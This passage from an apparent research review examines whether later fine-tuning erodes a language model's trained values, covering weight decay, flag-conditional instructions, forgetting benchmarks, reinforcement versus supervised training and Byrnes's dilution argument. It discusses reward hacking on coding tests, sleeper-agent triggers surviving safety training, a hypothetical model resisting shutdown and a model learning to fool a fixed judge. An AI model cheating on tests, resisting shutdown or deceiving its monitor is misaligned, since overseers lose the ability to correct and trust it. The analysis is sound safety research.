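Pretraining text is so broad that few abilities go completely unused, and most safety training comes afterwards. The long-run figures therefore matter mainly for a model that is trained again for a very long time on narrow data.

### How normalisation complicates the sum

A behaviour does not necessarily fade at the same rate as the weights behind it, because language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them to a standard size. If all the weights feeding such a layer shrink by the same factor, the rescaling cancels the change. An idle weight among active ones does lose influence, because gradient updates replenish only the active ones. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi) describes the balance that active weights can reach, in which the typical size of each update and the angle by which it turns a neuron's weights settle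 at steady values.

Weight decay also changes how large each update is relative to the weights. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, divide the learning rate by the overall size of a weight matrix to get an effective learning rate. If the matrix is half as large, the same update changes it by twice the fraction. They trained one model with a decay of 0.1 and another with none, adjusting the second model's learning rate to match the first's effective rate. The loss curves differed by only 0.0048 on average, less than the difference from changing the random seed in their reference configuration.

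Weight decay may therefore harm idle behaviours mostly indirectly, by strengthening interference. It keeps the weights small, so each coding update makes a proportionally larger change to weights that a refusal also needs. However, the evidence is limited to pretraining loss, and Pinto and colleagues found that an average loss can hide damage to rare cases.

### A condition that never varies

Weight decay can also change a rule whose weights are all in use. Consider the output

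$$y = b + wf,$$

where $f$ is a flag, $w$ is the weight on the flag and $b$ is a bias, which contributes the same amount whatever the flag is. Start with $b=0$ and $w=2$, so the output is 0 when the flag is 0 and 2 when the flag is 1. Now train only on examples in which the flag is 1 and the desired output is 2.

The rule already fits these examples perfectly, but so does any other pair with $b+w=2$. Weight decay pulls towards the pair with the smallest sum of squares, $b=w=1$, which lowers the sum from 4 to 2. This moves the output for a flag of 0 from 0 to 1, halfway to the answer for a flag of 1, even though training included no examples with a flag of 0.

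This is just as slow as the decay of an idle weight. Because the flag is always 1, $b$ and $w$ get identical gradients, which cannot change the difference between them. Only decay can, so $w-b=2(1-\eta\lambda)^t$. As long as the examples hold $b+w$ near 2, the output for a flag of 0 is

$$b \approx 1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t.$$

It reaches 0.5 after one half-life, or 693,000 steps at the fine-tuning settings above.

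Variation in the training data prevents the change. Suppose some examples have a flag of 2 and a desired output of 4. Only $b=0$ and $w=2$ fit both kinds of example, so the output for a flag of 0 stays close to 0 even though the data still doesn't include that case.

Errors on the training examples can change the output for the missing case much faster than weight decay does. If the desired output for a flag of 1 is 3 instead of 2, gradient descent divides the correction equally between $b$ and $w$, reaching $b=0.5$ and $w=2.5$. The output for a flag of 0 then rises from 0 to 0.5, even without weight decay. This is another case of interference, and it can happen in only a few steps.

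Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, showed that a network can lose a general rule just because its training data shrink. They trained one-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). Such a network may first memorise its examples and only much later learn the general rule, a transition called grokking. The researchers then continued training networks that had learned the rule, using only a small subset of the same sums. Below a critical number of examples, accuracy on the other sums fell to near zero, an effect they call ungrokking.

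Varma and colleagues propose that weight decay strengthens whichever mechanism gives confident answers with the smallest weights. The general rule needs the same size of weights however many sums it covers, while a memorised table needs larger weights with each additional sum. When only a few sums are left, the table needs smaller weights than the rule. As this explanation predicts, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. The experiment is the closest demonstration that disuse can destroy a working general ability, because the later training contained no new examples and nothing that contradicted the rule. But the networks were tiny and were trained until they stopped changing, and ordinary fine-tuning never runs that long. Grokking can also occur without weight decay, so Varma and colleagues consider their explanation incomplete.

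### Training on one branch of an instruction

Xu, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible*, looked for hard-wiring in full-sized language models, usually a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. They call their method behaviour-compatible training. Each experiment pairs an initial behaviour, which the model already shows, with an alternate one. The two give the same answers on the training prompts but different ones on a separate set of test prompts. They train the model on the shared answers, then check which behaviour it shows on the test prompts. They call a switch to the alternate behaviour "transfer".

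The researchers' settings include one of this form, in which a model gets benign fine-tuning and is then tested on refusals. Most of the others use arbitrary instructions about language or style, and they are useful here because they largely avoid the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Their training data reinforce following the instruction, so any loss of the unused branch goes against what the data generally teach.

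In a typical flag setup, the prompt tells the model to do one thing if a flag is 0 and another thing otherwise, and every training prompt sets the flag to 0. After supervised training on answers from GPT-4o mini, the Qwen model almost always ignored the flag in test prompts and did what it had done in training. GPT-4o mini followed the instruction on the test prompts, so the Qwen model wasn't copying this behavior from its teacher. The same thing happened when the condition was a year or a number below 0.9.

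When the researchers removed the conditional and told the model what to do in the current prompt, transfer became much less common. It still occurred in some cases, with little apparent pattern.

| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in English | Answer in Spanish | Answers in English |
| Answer in Spanish | Answer in English | Follows the instruction |
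| Answer in English, French or German, as the tag says | Answer in Spanish | Follows the instruction |
| Answer in English, British English or Scottish English, as the tag says | Answer in Spanish | Answers in a form of English |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentions plants |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Follows the instruction |
| Solve the problem correctly | Make an arithmetic mistake | Solves the problem correctly |

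The rows with three languages fit the algebra of the flag. A model that must choose among English, French and German has to keep using the language tag, and it then also follows a tag that was absent from training. Three varieties of English evidently differ too little to have this effect. Other rows are harder to explain. Xu and colleagues suggest that English survives training in Spanish because Qwen's pretraining data contained so much more English, but they find this explanation unsatisfying. They have no explanation for why plants replace animals while elephants do not replace cats. The choice of teacher model also affected the results.

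Of the four training methods the researchers compared, supervised training on another model's answers caused transfer most often. Self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own earlier answers, caused it less often, as did reinforcement learning with two different reward functions. This ordering fits the interference explanation, because another model's answers produce larger errors than the model's own answers do. It also fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that on-policy training causes less forgetting.

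Larger Qwen models were more prone to transfer than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers. They are not fully confident in the trend, since the best learning rate may depend on model size in ways they didn't test. But Ji and colleagues also found that larger models lost trained behaviour faster, and both results are evidence that spare capacity does not by itself protect old behaviour.

Adding unrelated instruction data did not protect against transfer either. Even when this data made up 90% of the training examples, transfer still occurred, and it usually required fewer of the relevant examples. Only training on varied examples of the condition itself seemed to help reliably. In later runs, adding the original model's own answers to unrelated prompts reduced transfer more than adding Alpaca data did, and also preserved more of the model's other abilities.

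Transfer would mean little if training had damaged the model. At first, a switch counted as transfer only if the model kept over 90% of its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. MMLU requires only short answers, so a model could pass while losing its ability to reason or follow complicated instructions. After a reader raised the issue of instruction-following, the researchers also required over 90% of the original scores on olympiad problems and on FollowBench, a test of instruction-following. Self-distillation looked better under the stricter rule because it did less damage to other abilities, and the other main conclusions held.

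One of their smaller experiments tested something closer to a value, reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task. Inoculation prompting is meant to contain it by telling the model to hack during training, so that the model learns to hack only when told to. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this substantially reduced reward hacking when the test prompt contained a request for honest work. The researchers then replaced the instruction with a flag, with 0 for hacking and 1 for following the user's intentions, and trained with the flag at 0. When they set it to 1, the model hacked at least as much as it did without inoculation. Rewording the test prompt made the inoculation work again, so the model had not lost the ability to work honestly.

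### Why the unused branch changes first

Xu and colleagues consider three explanations. One is regularisation, which means pressures such as weight decay that favour smaller or simpler solutions. They illustrate it with a linear model much like the flag example, in which an input that never varies becomes part of the fixed output. But they argue that regularisation should also erode everything else that training leaves unused, yet the models kept most of their other abilities.

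They call their second explanation "saving work". If every training prompt asks for English, a model that always answers in English no longer needs to read the language tag. If the tags vary, the model has to read them anyway, and obeying a tag for one more language takes little extra work. This matches the protective effect of varied conditions, but the researchers have no mechanism for it and cannot calculate in advance what counts as less work.

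The remaining explanation is that ignoring part of the prompt slightly improves the model's predictions on the training data. For example, a stray mention of capital letters might occasionally lead the model to use them by mistake, and ignoring all such instructions would prevent that. This explanation cannot account for transfer under self-distillation, because there the model already predicts its own answers as well as it can. The researchers also found no strong link between the loss curves and transfer, and their best guess is that no short, general theory exists.

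The decay arithmetic strengthens the objection to regularisation. In the linear example, the difference between $w$ and $b$ has the same half-life as a weight that training never touches, so weight decay doesn't explain why a model would lose the flag before it loses its knowledge of chemistry. Weight decay is also too slow. The models used to compare flag settings with other settings had trained for at most 64 steps. Even at a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the output for the missing flag value would have moved by only 0.006 in that time.

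*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, a note from the same project, gives two more reasons to doubt that weight decay causes the transfer. First, most of its experiments used LoRA, where any decay would pull the model back towards its original behaviour of reading the flag. Second, the learning rate mattered far more than decay can explain. Under the decay formula, a rate ten times lower has the same effect if training lasts ten times as long. In the experiments, a rate $N$ times lower, with $N$ between 6 and 30, sometimes failed to cause transfer after $6N$ times as many steps, and in some settings even after $50N$ times as many.

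Random noise would give a pattern closer to this one. If the updates move the weights in random directions, their distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a learning rate ten times lower needs about a hundred times as many steps to move them as far. Kim and colleagues broke refusals with random noise alone. But noise doesn't explain why the flag is so fragile, and in some settings the gap was larger than this calculation predicts.

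Interference partly answers the objection about other abilities. The flag appears in every training prompt, so the part of the network that processes it is active and gets updated. Chemistry questions never appear, so much of the part that answers them may be inactive. In the linear example, a weight gets no gradient if its input is always 0 during training, but every error changes it if its input is always 1. The unused branch of an active rule may therefore be more fragile than an ability that training doesn't use at all. This explanation works best for supervised training on another model's answers, where the errors are consistent. Self-distillation lacks such errors, and it is unclear why it sometimes causes transfer.

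It is also uncertain whether the models lose the unused branch or just stop acting on it. The companion note found that about 40 examples often restored most of the reasoning ability that high learning rates had damaged, much as ten examples restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' models. The researchers take this as a sign that the ability was only shallowly suppressed, and the result with the reworded inoculation prompt also suggests suppression.

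### Branches that survive

Some unused branches persist. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues found that behaviour tied to an absent trigger survived later safety training. The companion note's results suggest that this survival depends partly on the learning rate of the later training.

Training can also attach a new behaviour to a condition instead of removing the condition. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that, after training on narrowly harmful data, behaved worse both in general and in contexts that resembled that data. In the linear example, the general tendency corresponds to the bias and the contextual tendency to the weight on the flag. Later corrective training reduced the general tendency but did not always eliminate the contextual one. *Conditionalization confounds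 inoculation prompting results* warns that a constant feature of the training prompts, such as a fixed system prompt, can become a condition for the new behaviour. So a constant condition can drop out of a rule or become more important to it, depending on how training divides the correction between the bias and the weight.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that suppression can come first and deeper loss later. The study pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences from the same grammar with some rules deleted. Behaviour based on the deleted rules disappeared quickly, but the information about those rules inside the network, and the ability to make predictions from it, deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. The fine-tuning did more than leave the deleted rules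 unused, because training to predict the next token lowers the probability of every continuation that never occurs. Still, the result suggests that the quick recoveries seen after short fine-tuning may not be possible after a much longer run.

In the running example, the risk to the model's acceptance of shutdown may depend on whether the coding prompts mention shutdown. Suppose the standing instructions always say to stop if the operator announces a shutdown, and no operator ever does. The condition is then present but never varies, as in the flag settings, and the model could learn to ignore it. If the prompts never mention shutdown, accepting it is more like an ability that goes completely unused, and this kind of hard-wiring is less likely. Varied interruptions, such as operators pausing a job, changing it or cancelling part of it, might keep the model attending to what operators say,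 much as several languages kept Qwen reading the language tag. Nobody has tested this for shutdown, and the plants and elephants are a reason not to count on it.

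## How much survives full post-training

Most of the experiments so far took a finished chat model and trained it on one small dataset. Commercial models go through several much longer training stages, on data that developers have carefully mixed and tested, so the small experiments may be a poor guide to how much commercial models lose. Comparing released models with the earlier versions they came from is a more direct check.

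Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, made this comparison for nearly 30 pairs of models. Some pairs were a base model and its chat version. Others were a general model and a version specialised in code or maths, or a chat model and a version trained further in step-by-step reasoning. Both models in a pair answered the same multiple-choice questions from 12 public benchmarks, which divide into about 100 smaller tests.

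### Counting answers that go from right to wrong

Let $F$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly before training but wrongly afterwards, and $B$ the share it answers wrongly before but correctly afterwards. Average accuracy changes by $B-F$, so a model can forget a lot without its average falling. Harmon and colleagues therefore report the two shares separately.

They also correct for guessing, since a lucky guess that later turns into a wrong answer looks like forgetting. If each question has $k$ options, and accuracy is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is about

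$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a').$$

The fraction estimates how many of the earlier correct answers were lucky, because every lucky guess should come with $k-1$ unlucky ones. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with no gains to offset the losses. Raw forgetting is 10%, chance accounts for 2 points, and 8% remains. (The paper puts the remainder at about 6%, which does not follow from its own formula.)

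Most of Harmon and colleagues' pairs had low or moderate forgetting, with moderate defined as 10% to 20%. They point out that this is far less than earlier research on forgetting in language models would suggest. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, Llama 3.1 8B forgot 10.8% overall when it became a chat model, but 25.3% in the culture category and 20.6% in the knowledge category. These labels are broader than the tests behind them. Culture consists of one test about sports and one about recommending films, and knowledge includes a test of counting objects.

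Larger models usually forgot less, whereas in Ji and colleagues' elasticity experiments, larger models lost trained behaviour faster. For Qwen2.5, the overall loss from chat training fell from 8.5% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 6.7% in the 32-billion-parameter model. In the knowledge category, however, the loss rose from 6.8% to 15.3% and was highest, at 23.4%, in the 14-billion-parameter model.

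The correction for guessing could leave forgetting overstated because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random, but a model's reasoning also varies from run to run. If an unchanged model had a 70% chance of answering each four-option question correctly, 21% of its answers would go from right to wrong between two runs, and the correction would remove only 3 percentage points of that. This noise must be much smaller in strong models, because INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, showed only 1.3% forgetting after further reinforcement learning. It could still inflate the figures for weaker models and partly explain why larger models appear to forget less.

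### One lost item in a large test

In the preprint, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model that received a little extra training in reasoning improved by about 2 points on questions about safety and truthfulness. Its answers changed from wrong to right on 9.4% of those questions but from right to wrong on 7.5%, a loss that the average score alone would not reveal.

The problem is worse for a rarely exercised value. If one question in a test of 10,000 concerns shutdown and the model starts getting it wrong, the average falls by only a hundredth of a point and $F$ rises by the same amount. Counting item by item therefore helps only if someone looks up which items changed. Harmon and colleagues argue that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Similarly, getting better at declining fraud requests doesn't make up for resisting shutdown.

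A low forgetting rate is also less reassuring when every item matters. Suppose a developer wants 20 separate commitments to survive, and each independently has an 8% chance of being lost. The chance that all 20 survive is $0.92^{20}$, or about 19%. Real commitments are probably not independent, and nobody knows whether they are lost as easily as quiz answers.

### Whether safety questions fare worse

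The preprint's safety and truthfulness category allows a rough test of premise 2, that models lose rarely used values sooner than other idle abilities. The category includes questions about moral disputes, business ethics, common falsehoods and harmful requests. The figures below, for models with large amounts of reasoning training, are each loss divided by the share of questions the model knew beforehand, after the correction for guessing.

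| Model after training | Known safety and truthfulness answers lost | Known answers lost in all categories |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | 1% | 2% |
| OpenThinker2 (32B) | 5% | 4% |
| OpenThinker3 (7B) | 17% | 14% |
| OpenThinker (7B) | 17% | 20% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning (14B) | 20% | 21% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | 28% | 28% |
| Open Math 2 (8B) | 54% | 53% |

The models lost safety answers at almost the same rate as everything else. This looks like ordinary forgetting, with no special weakness in safety. The last row is weak evidence about safety training, because Open Math 2's starting scores match those of a Llama base model.

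Knowledge benchmarks are only indirect evidence about values. Whether a model can identify the immoral act in a multiple-choice question doesn't determine whether it will help a user commit that act. Some of the losses also came from the way models presented their answers. Harmon and colleagues found that the Nemotron models often put their answers inside Python code, and that other models gave a number where the question asked for a letter. Such errors would lower the scores in every category alike, which may be one reason the two columns agree so well. The 2026 version of the paper adds a second model as a grader to handle these cases. Harmon and colleagues accept that a model may still have knowledge it fails to produce, so their figures can't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

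### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Many current models finish training with a long stage of reinforcement learning, as in the running example. Harmon and colleagues group it with supervised fine-tuning because they saw similar forgetting from both. For example, they compared two 32-billion-parameter models that started from the same Qwen base. QwQ, which they classify under reinforcement learning and supervised reasoning training, forgot 5.4%, and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers forgot 6.0%. But released models also differ in their data, length of training and much else. Experiments that control for these factors more closely find a large difference in forgetting between the two methods.

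Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, then compared supervised and reinforcement-trained versions that were equally good at it. The reward depended only on success or failure, and there was no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left the models' old abilities almost unchanged. Supervised training weakened them, most sharply when the new task was maths, where even a small improvement came with a large loss of old abilities.

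Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct answers. A supervised example prescribes one of them, however unlikely the model was to give it. Reinforcement learning makes the correct answers that the model already gives more probable. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over answers to one prompt, and $S$ the total probability it gives to correct ones. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct answers,

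$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{correct}}) - \log S.$$

Here $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the original distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. The first term on the right is zero only when $q$ equals $p_{\text{correct}}$, so $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the perfect solution closest to the original, at a distance of $-\log S$.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small image network. The network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and then trained on a version of the digit task in which any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. For example, given an image of a 4, the network might initially give probability 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "8", 0.001 to "0" and the rest to odd digits. Answering only with even digits, in their existing proportions, would require a divergence of about 0.5 from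 the original network. Learning from labels that call every even digit "0" would require about 6.9, although both solutions would score perfectly on the new task.

In this network, divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The corresponding figure for language models was 71%. How far the weights moved was a much worse predictor, explaining between 34% and 58% of the variation in the image network, even with each change weighted by the Fisher information. This is a problem for theories that predict forgetting from movement in sensitive directions alone, such as Springer and colleagues' curvature theory.

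The researchers could also calculate which fully correct labels were closest to the original image network's outputs. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the answers a model learns from seem to matter more than the algorithm.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution closest to the original model, but the proof requires that any mixture of two reachable distributions also be reachable (convexity). Neural networks don't generally meet this condition. The theorem also measures divergence as $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, while the best predictor of forgetting was the reverse, $D_{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. The difference mattered little in the image network, where the theorem's version explained 93% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they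 can't yet explain why divergence on a new task disturbs old abilities.

### Fresh data or a small divergence

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two kinds of training on Llama and Qwen chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one new task and measured its average drop in performance on the other tasks. The answers used for supervised training came from a larger Llama model. The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are given below in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

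| Model and new task | Supervised: gain, and loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain, and loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
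| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

The loss column is based on an average over five tasks. Two of them are sets of safety tests, which makes these results more relevant to values than most studies of forgetting. But a 5-point fall on one safety test would lower the average by only one point, and a gain in maths could cancel it.

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence from the original model and losses on other tasks. Divergence therefore explained about 27% of the variation in losses, much less than Shenfeld and colleagues found, though they fitted a curve rather than a straight line. Training one Qwen model on general knowledge with answers from its original version produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points. Using answers from the larger Llama model produced a greater divergence, 9.2, but a smaller loss, 11.9 points. The correlation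 may be weak partly because it pools different tasks. In the smaller models, supervised training on the arithmetic puzzles produced divergences of 800 to 1,250, compared with less than 50 for general knowledge, but losses were not consistently greater.

Chen and colleagues attribute the limited forgetting under reinforcement learning to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, which doesn't compare each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, learned less but in most cases forgot about as little. Supervised training on the original model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but most of it disappeared when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A developer who can't run full reinforcement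 learning could therefore avoid much of the forgetting by regularly regenerating the training answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that on-policy data made the difference, so the two groups disagree mainly about how well divergence summarises its effect. If divergence were a reliable gauge, a developer could monitor it during the coding run and stop when it grew too large. But at a correlation of 0.52, low divergence would be only weak evidence that any particular value had survived.

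### What this implies for a long coding run

The formula for the closest solution suggests that the protection should weaken when the original model rarely succeeds at the new task. If the model repairs a program correctly half the time, perfect success requires a divergence of at least 0.7 on that prompt. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the minimum is 6.9. Training that makes the model more reliable at what it can already do should therefore disturb little else, while teaching it to solve problems it almost never solved has to move it much further. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, which represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks in a simple distribution, reinforcement learning likewise began to damage the old peak when the new one lay far from the model's starting point.

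Staying close to the original model also doesn't protect a value that conflicts with the reward. Suppose the model passes a program's tests honestly in 9% of attempts, passes by cheating in 1%, and fails in the rest. If the tests can't detect cheating, the perfect-scoring model closest to the original keeps the nine-to-one ratio of honest passes to cheating. Reinforcement learning that makes only this smallest possible change therefore raises cheating from 1% to 10% of attempts.

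If nothing in the coding tasks resembled a shutdown, reinforcement learning on them would not directly change a model's acceptance of shutdown, which would therefore be safer than its honesty. The experiments suggest that side effects would be small, but the training runs were short. Chen and colleagues trained their models for two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, which is far too little to test whether enough reinforcement learning dilutes everything else a model has learned.

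### Measuring values as stances

Bhatia and colleagues studied the positions that models take on contested questions, which are closer to values. They turned 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries into questions, removed the purely factual ones and chose 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o assigned each answer probabilities of being supportive, neutral and opposed. The study defines a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities over the topic's questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

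The values a model learned in supervised fine-tuning depended on the dataset, although nobody had designed the data to teach values. The small Llama model that quickly became more neutral on immigration had trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. When the same base model trained on Alpaca, it became only 0.01 more neutral and 0.15 more supportive. The results differed because 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

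Bhatia and colleagues tested whether preference tuning changes values so little because the paired answers take similar stances. They generated a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised the probability that the small Llama model supported immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, left that probability unchanged, though it changed more when the penalty was weaker.

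These results are some of the best evidence against erosion through disuse. Ordinary preference data gave the models almost no incentive to keep or change their stances, and the stances mostly remained after three passes over the data. When values changed a lot, the data favored the change. However, these results concern stances on topics such as immigration, which differ from commitments that a model has to act on even when doing so makes it do worse at its task.

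The shifts were small but consistent on one common preference dataset. The study reports changes for three topics under three training methods, and the probability of a neutral answer fell in all nine cases, by between 0.05 and 0.24. Neutrality on contested questions is a form of restraint, so it may be rewarded less when people or models judge answers by how helpful they are. These losses could add up over a longer run of training, even though each stage looks harmless.

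Evidence from a commercial pipeline also suggests that supervised fine-tuning has a lasting influence. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026, compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Both versions of each model scored similarly on harmful requests, moral dilemmas and cheating in a programming task, and behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts. The later training stages therefore changed these behaviours little.

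That is encouraging because it seems to count against premise 5, that ordinary practice fails to repair losses. Here, ordinary practice seems to have either avoided the losses or repaired them. We can't tell which from the comparison, since later stages may have included their own safety training. The researchers had not expected the result, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. The result is also limited because the tests covered behaviours that developers routinely check and are therefore most likely to have protected.

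### Traits that developers write into the weights

Values normally come from training, so researchers rarely know which weights hold them. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* by writing a trait into the weights. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its internal activations, and editing the weights can make the change permanent. The researchers used such edits to make five chat models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, either stop refusing requests or give shorter answers. They then trained the models further on ordinary data.

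The edit against refusal lost 69% of its effect on average under supervised fine-tuning, but only 2% under reinforcement learning from human feedback. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each setup pushed against the new behaviour, which depended on the data as well as the algorithm. The result is therefore consistent with the advantage of on-policy training but doesn't isolate its effect. An earlier version of the study, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, reports that the traits persisted unless the training data contradicted them, in which case they weakened, so conflict again mattered more than disuse.

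Supervised training had reversed only 0.4% of the edit, even though most of the edit's effect on behaviour had gone. The earlier version suggests that the models had developed other pathways around it. Unlike in the usual case, the fading made the models safer, because the trait that faded was a failure to refuse. The same could happen to a trait that a developer wants to keep, although a value learned in training is probably more spread out than an edit along one direction. If the coding model developed a way around its acceptance of shutdown, the original weights could look almost unchanged on inspection. Glass and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the behaviour again after any further training.

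## Whether simpler goals are what remains

Premise 4 is that when training weakens some of a model's values, simpler and more often rewarded goals take their place. In the coding model of the running example, that could mean a drive to make tests pass. But the weakening alone doesn't determine what replaces those values. There are at least three other possibilities, and they predict different behaviour when an operator announces a shutdown mid-job.

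| What is left | What the coding model does at a shutdown | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model's behaviour | Continues the scene as human writing might, sometimes stopping politely and sometimes playing the defiant robot | Its choices resemble those of the base model |
| The goal that training rewarded most | Keeps working while the tests still fail, but stops readily once they pass | Resistance depends on whether stopping would cost it a reward |
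| A simpler version of the old values | Follows a cruder rule, such as obeying whoever wrote last | Exceptions and fine distinctions disappear first |
| Incoherence | Stops or carries on depending on the wording | No ranking of outcomes fits its choices |

The most dangerous of these is the heavily rewarded goal, because a model with one clear aim could resist competently. Refusal counts aren't enough to tell whether a model has such a goal or has returned to its pretrained behaviour. A model that answers harmful requests after training on Alpaca may be doing what that training rewarded, or it may be behaving like its base version, which often answers such requests too. Elasticity is a reason to expect a return to pretrained behaviour, and Bach and colleagues found some evidence of one in models' outputs.

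### The dilution argument

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that a very long period of learning would leave only the rewarded goal. He starts by noting that an AI able to found companies or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

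An imitative AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. A consequentialist AI, as the term is used here, wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. It will lie or cheat whenever that works, so Byrnes expects consequentialist AIs to be ruthless unless their designers find a way to prevent it. Imitative AIs are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation during pretraining.

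The trouble begins when a model has to go far beyond anything people have written. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. When the box opens, they have made as much progress as humanity has made since the Stone Age. He argues that this would require several things:

1. The models must store whole new fields of knowledge. The context window, which is the text a model can consider at once, won't be enough, because models struggle with large bodies of interconnected ideas unlike anything in their training. Their weights therefore have to keep changing.
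2. Something must decide which new ideas the weights should absorb, since errors would otherwise compound.
3. That selection has to depend on what actually works, which makes it an objective in all but name.
4. As learning continues, updates from this objective approach 100% of all the training the models have ever had. The niceness they learned in pretraining is diluted away, and ruthless pursuit of the objective remains.

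Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in this open-ended way, and he expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI. He is considering what would happen if language models could learn this way and had far more training than any coding run involves.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay who was planning a series of essays on continual learning doubted that the share would ever reach 100%, because developers could keep character training as a fixed part of the mix. Character training teaches a model a chosen personality and set of values. The commenter added that a model might also reinforce its values by interpreting new experiences in light of them. People, for example, often set goals that serve their values and notice when success at a goal starts to conflict with those values. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that character training and prompting would keep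 AIs based on language models decent, but had less confidence about superintelligence.

### Why the share of training is not enough

A small calculation helps to show where the two sides disagree. Let $v$ be the strength of a value, from 0 (gone) to 1 (intact). Suppose each character-training update closes a fraction $a$ of the gap between $v$ and 1, while each other update closes a fraction $b$ of the gap between $v$ and 0. If character training makes up a share $c$ of the updates, the value settles near

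$$v^* = \frac{ca}{ca+(1-c)b}.$$

If 5% of updates support the value and the rest push against it equally hard, it falls to 0.05. If the rest push only a hundredth as hard, it settles at 0.84. If they don't push against it at all, it stays at 1, however few updates support it. Further updates therefore can't dilute a value unless they push against it, just as a million extra steps made no difference in the two-weight example.

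Byrnes's objective might well work against honesty, since lying sometimes helps achieve it. It is less obvious that inventing new sciences would work against concern for animals. The argument is strongest for values that hinder success, which are not necessarily the ones that training rarely exercises.

In effect, Byrnes answers the commenter that $a$ would shrink. *A List of Research Directions in Character Training* describes the first openly available character training method. It starts with a stronger model that has a constitution, a written statement of the desired character, in its context. Preference tuning then teaches the constitution to the model in training. Byrnes argues that such methods work because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually are. If everyone who made that promise had then lied, the same training would produce a liar. As the weights move away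 from their pretrained state, there is less reason to expect a statement of good principles to produce good behaviour.

Developers could instead use a second model with fixed weights to judge the first one's conduct. Byrnes expects strong training against a fixed judge to teach the first model to fool it. Weak training would avoid this, but would eventually fail to correct a model that had drifted far enough.

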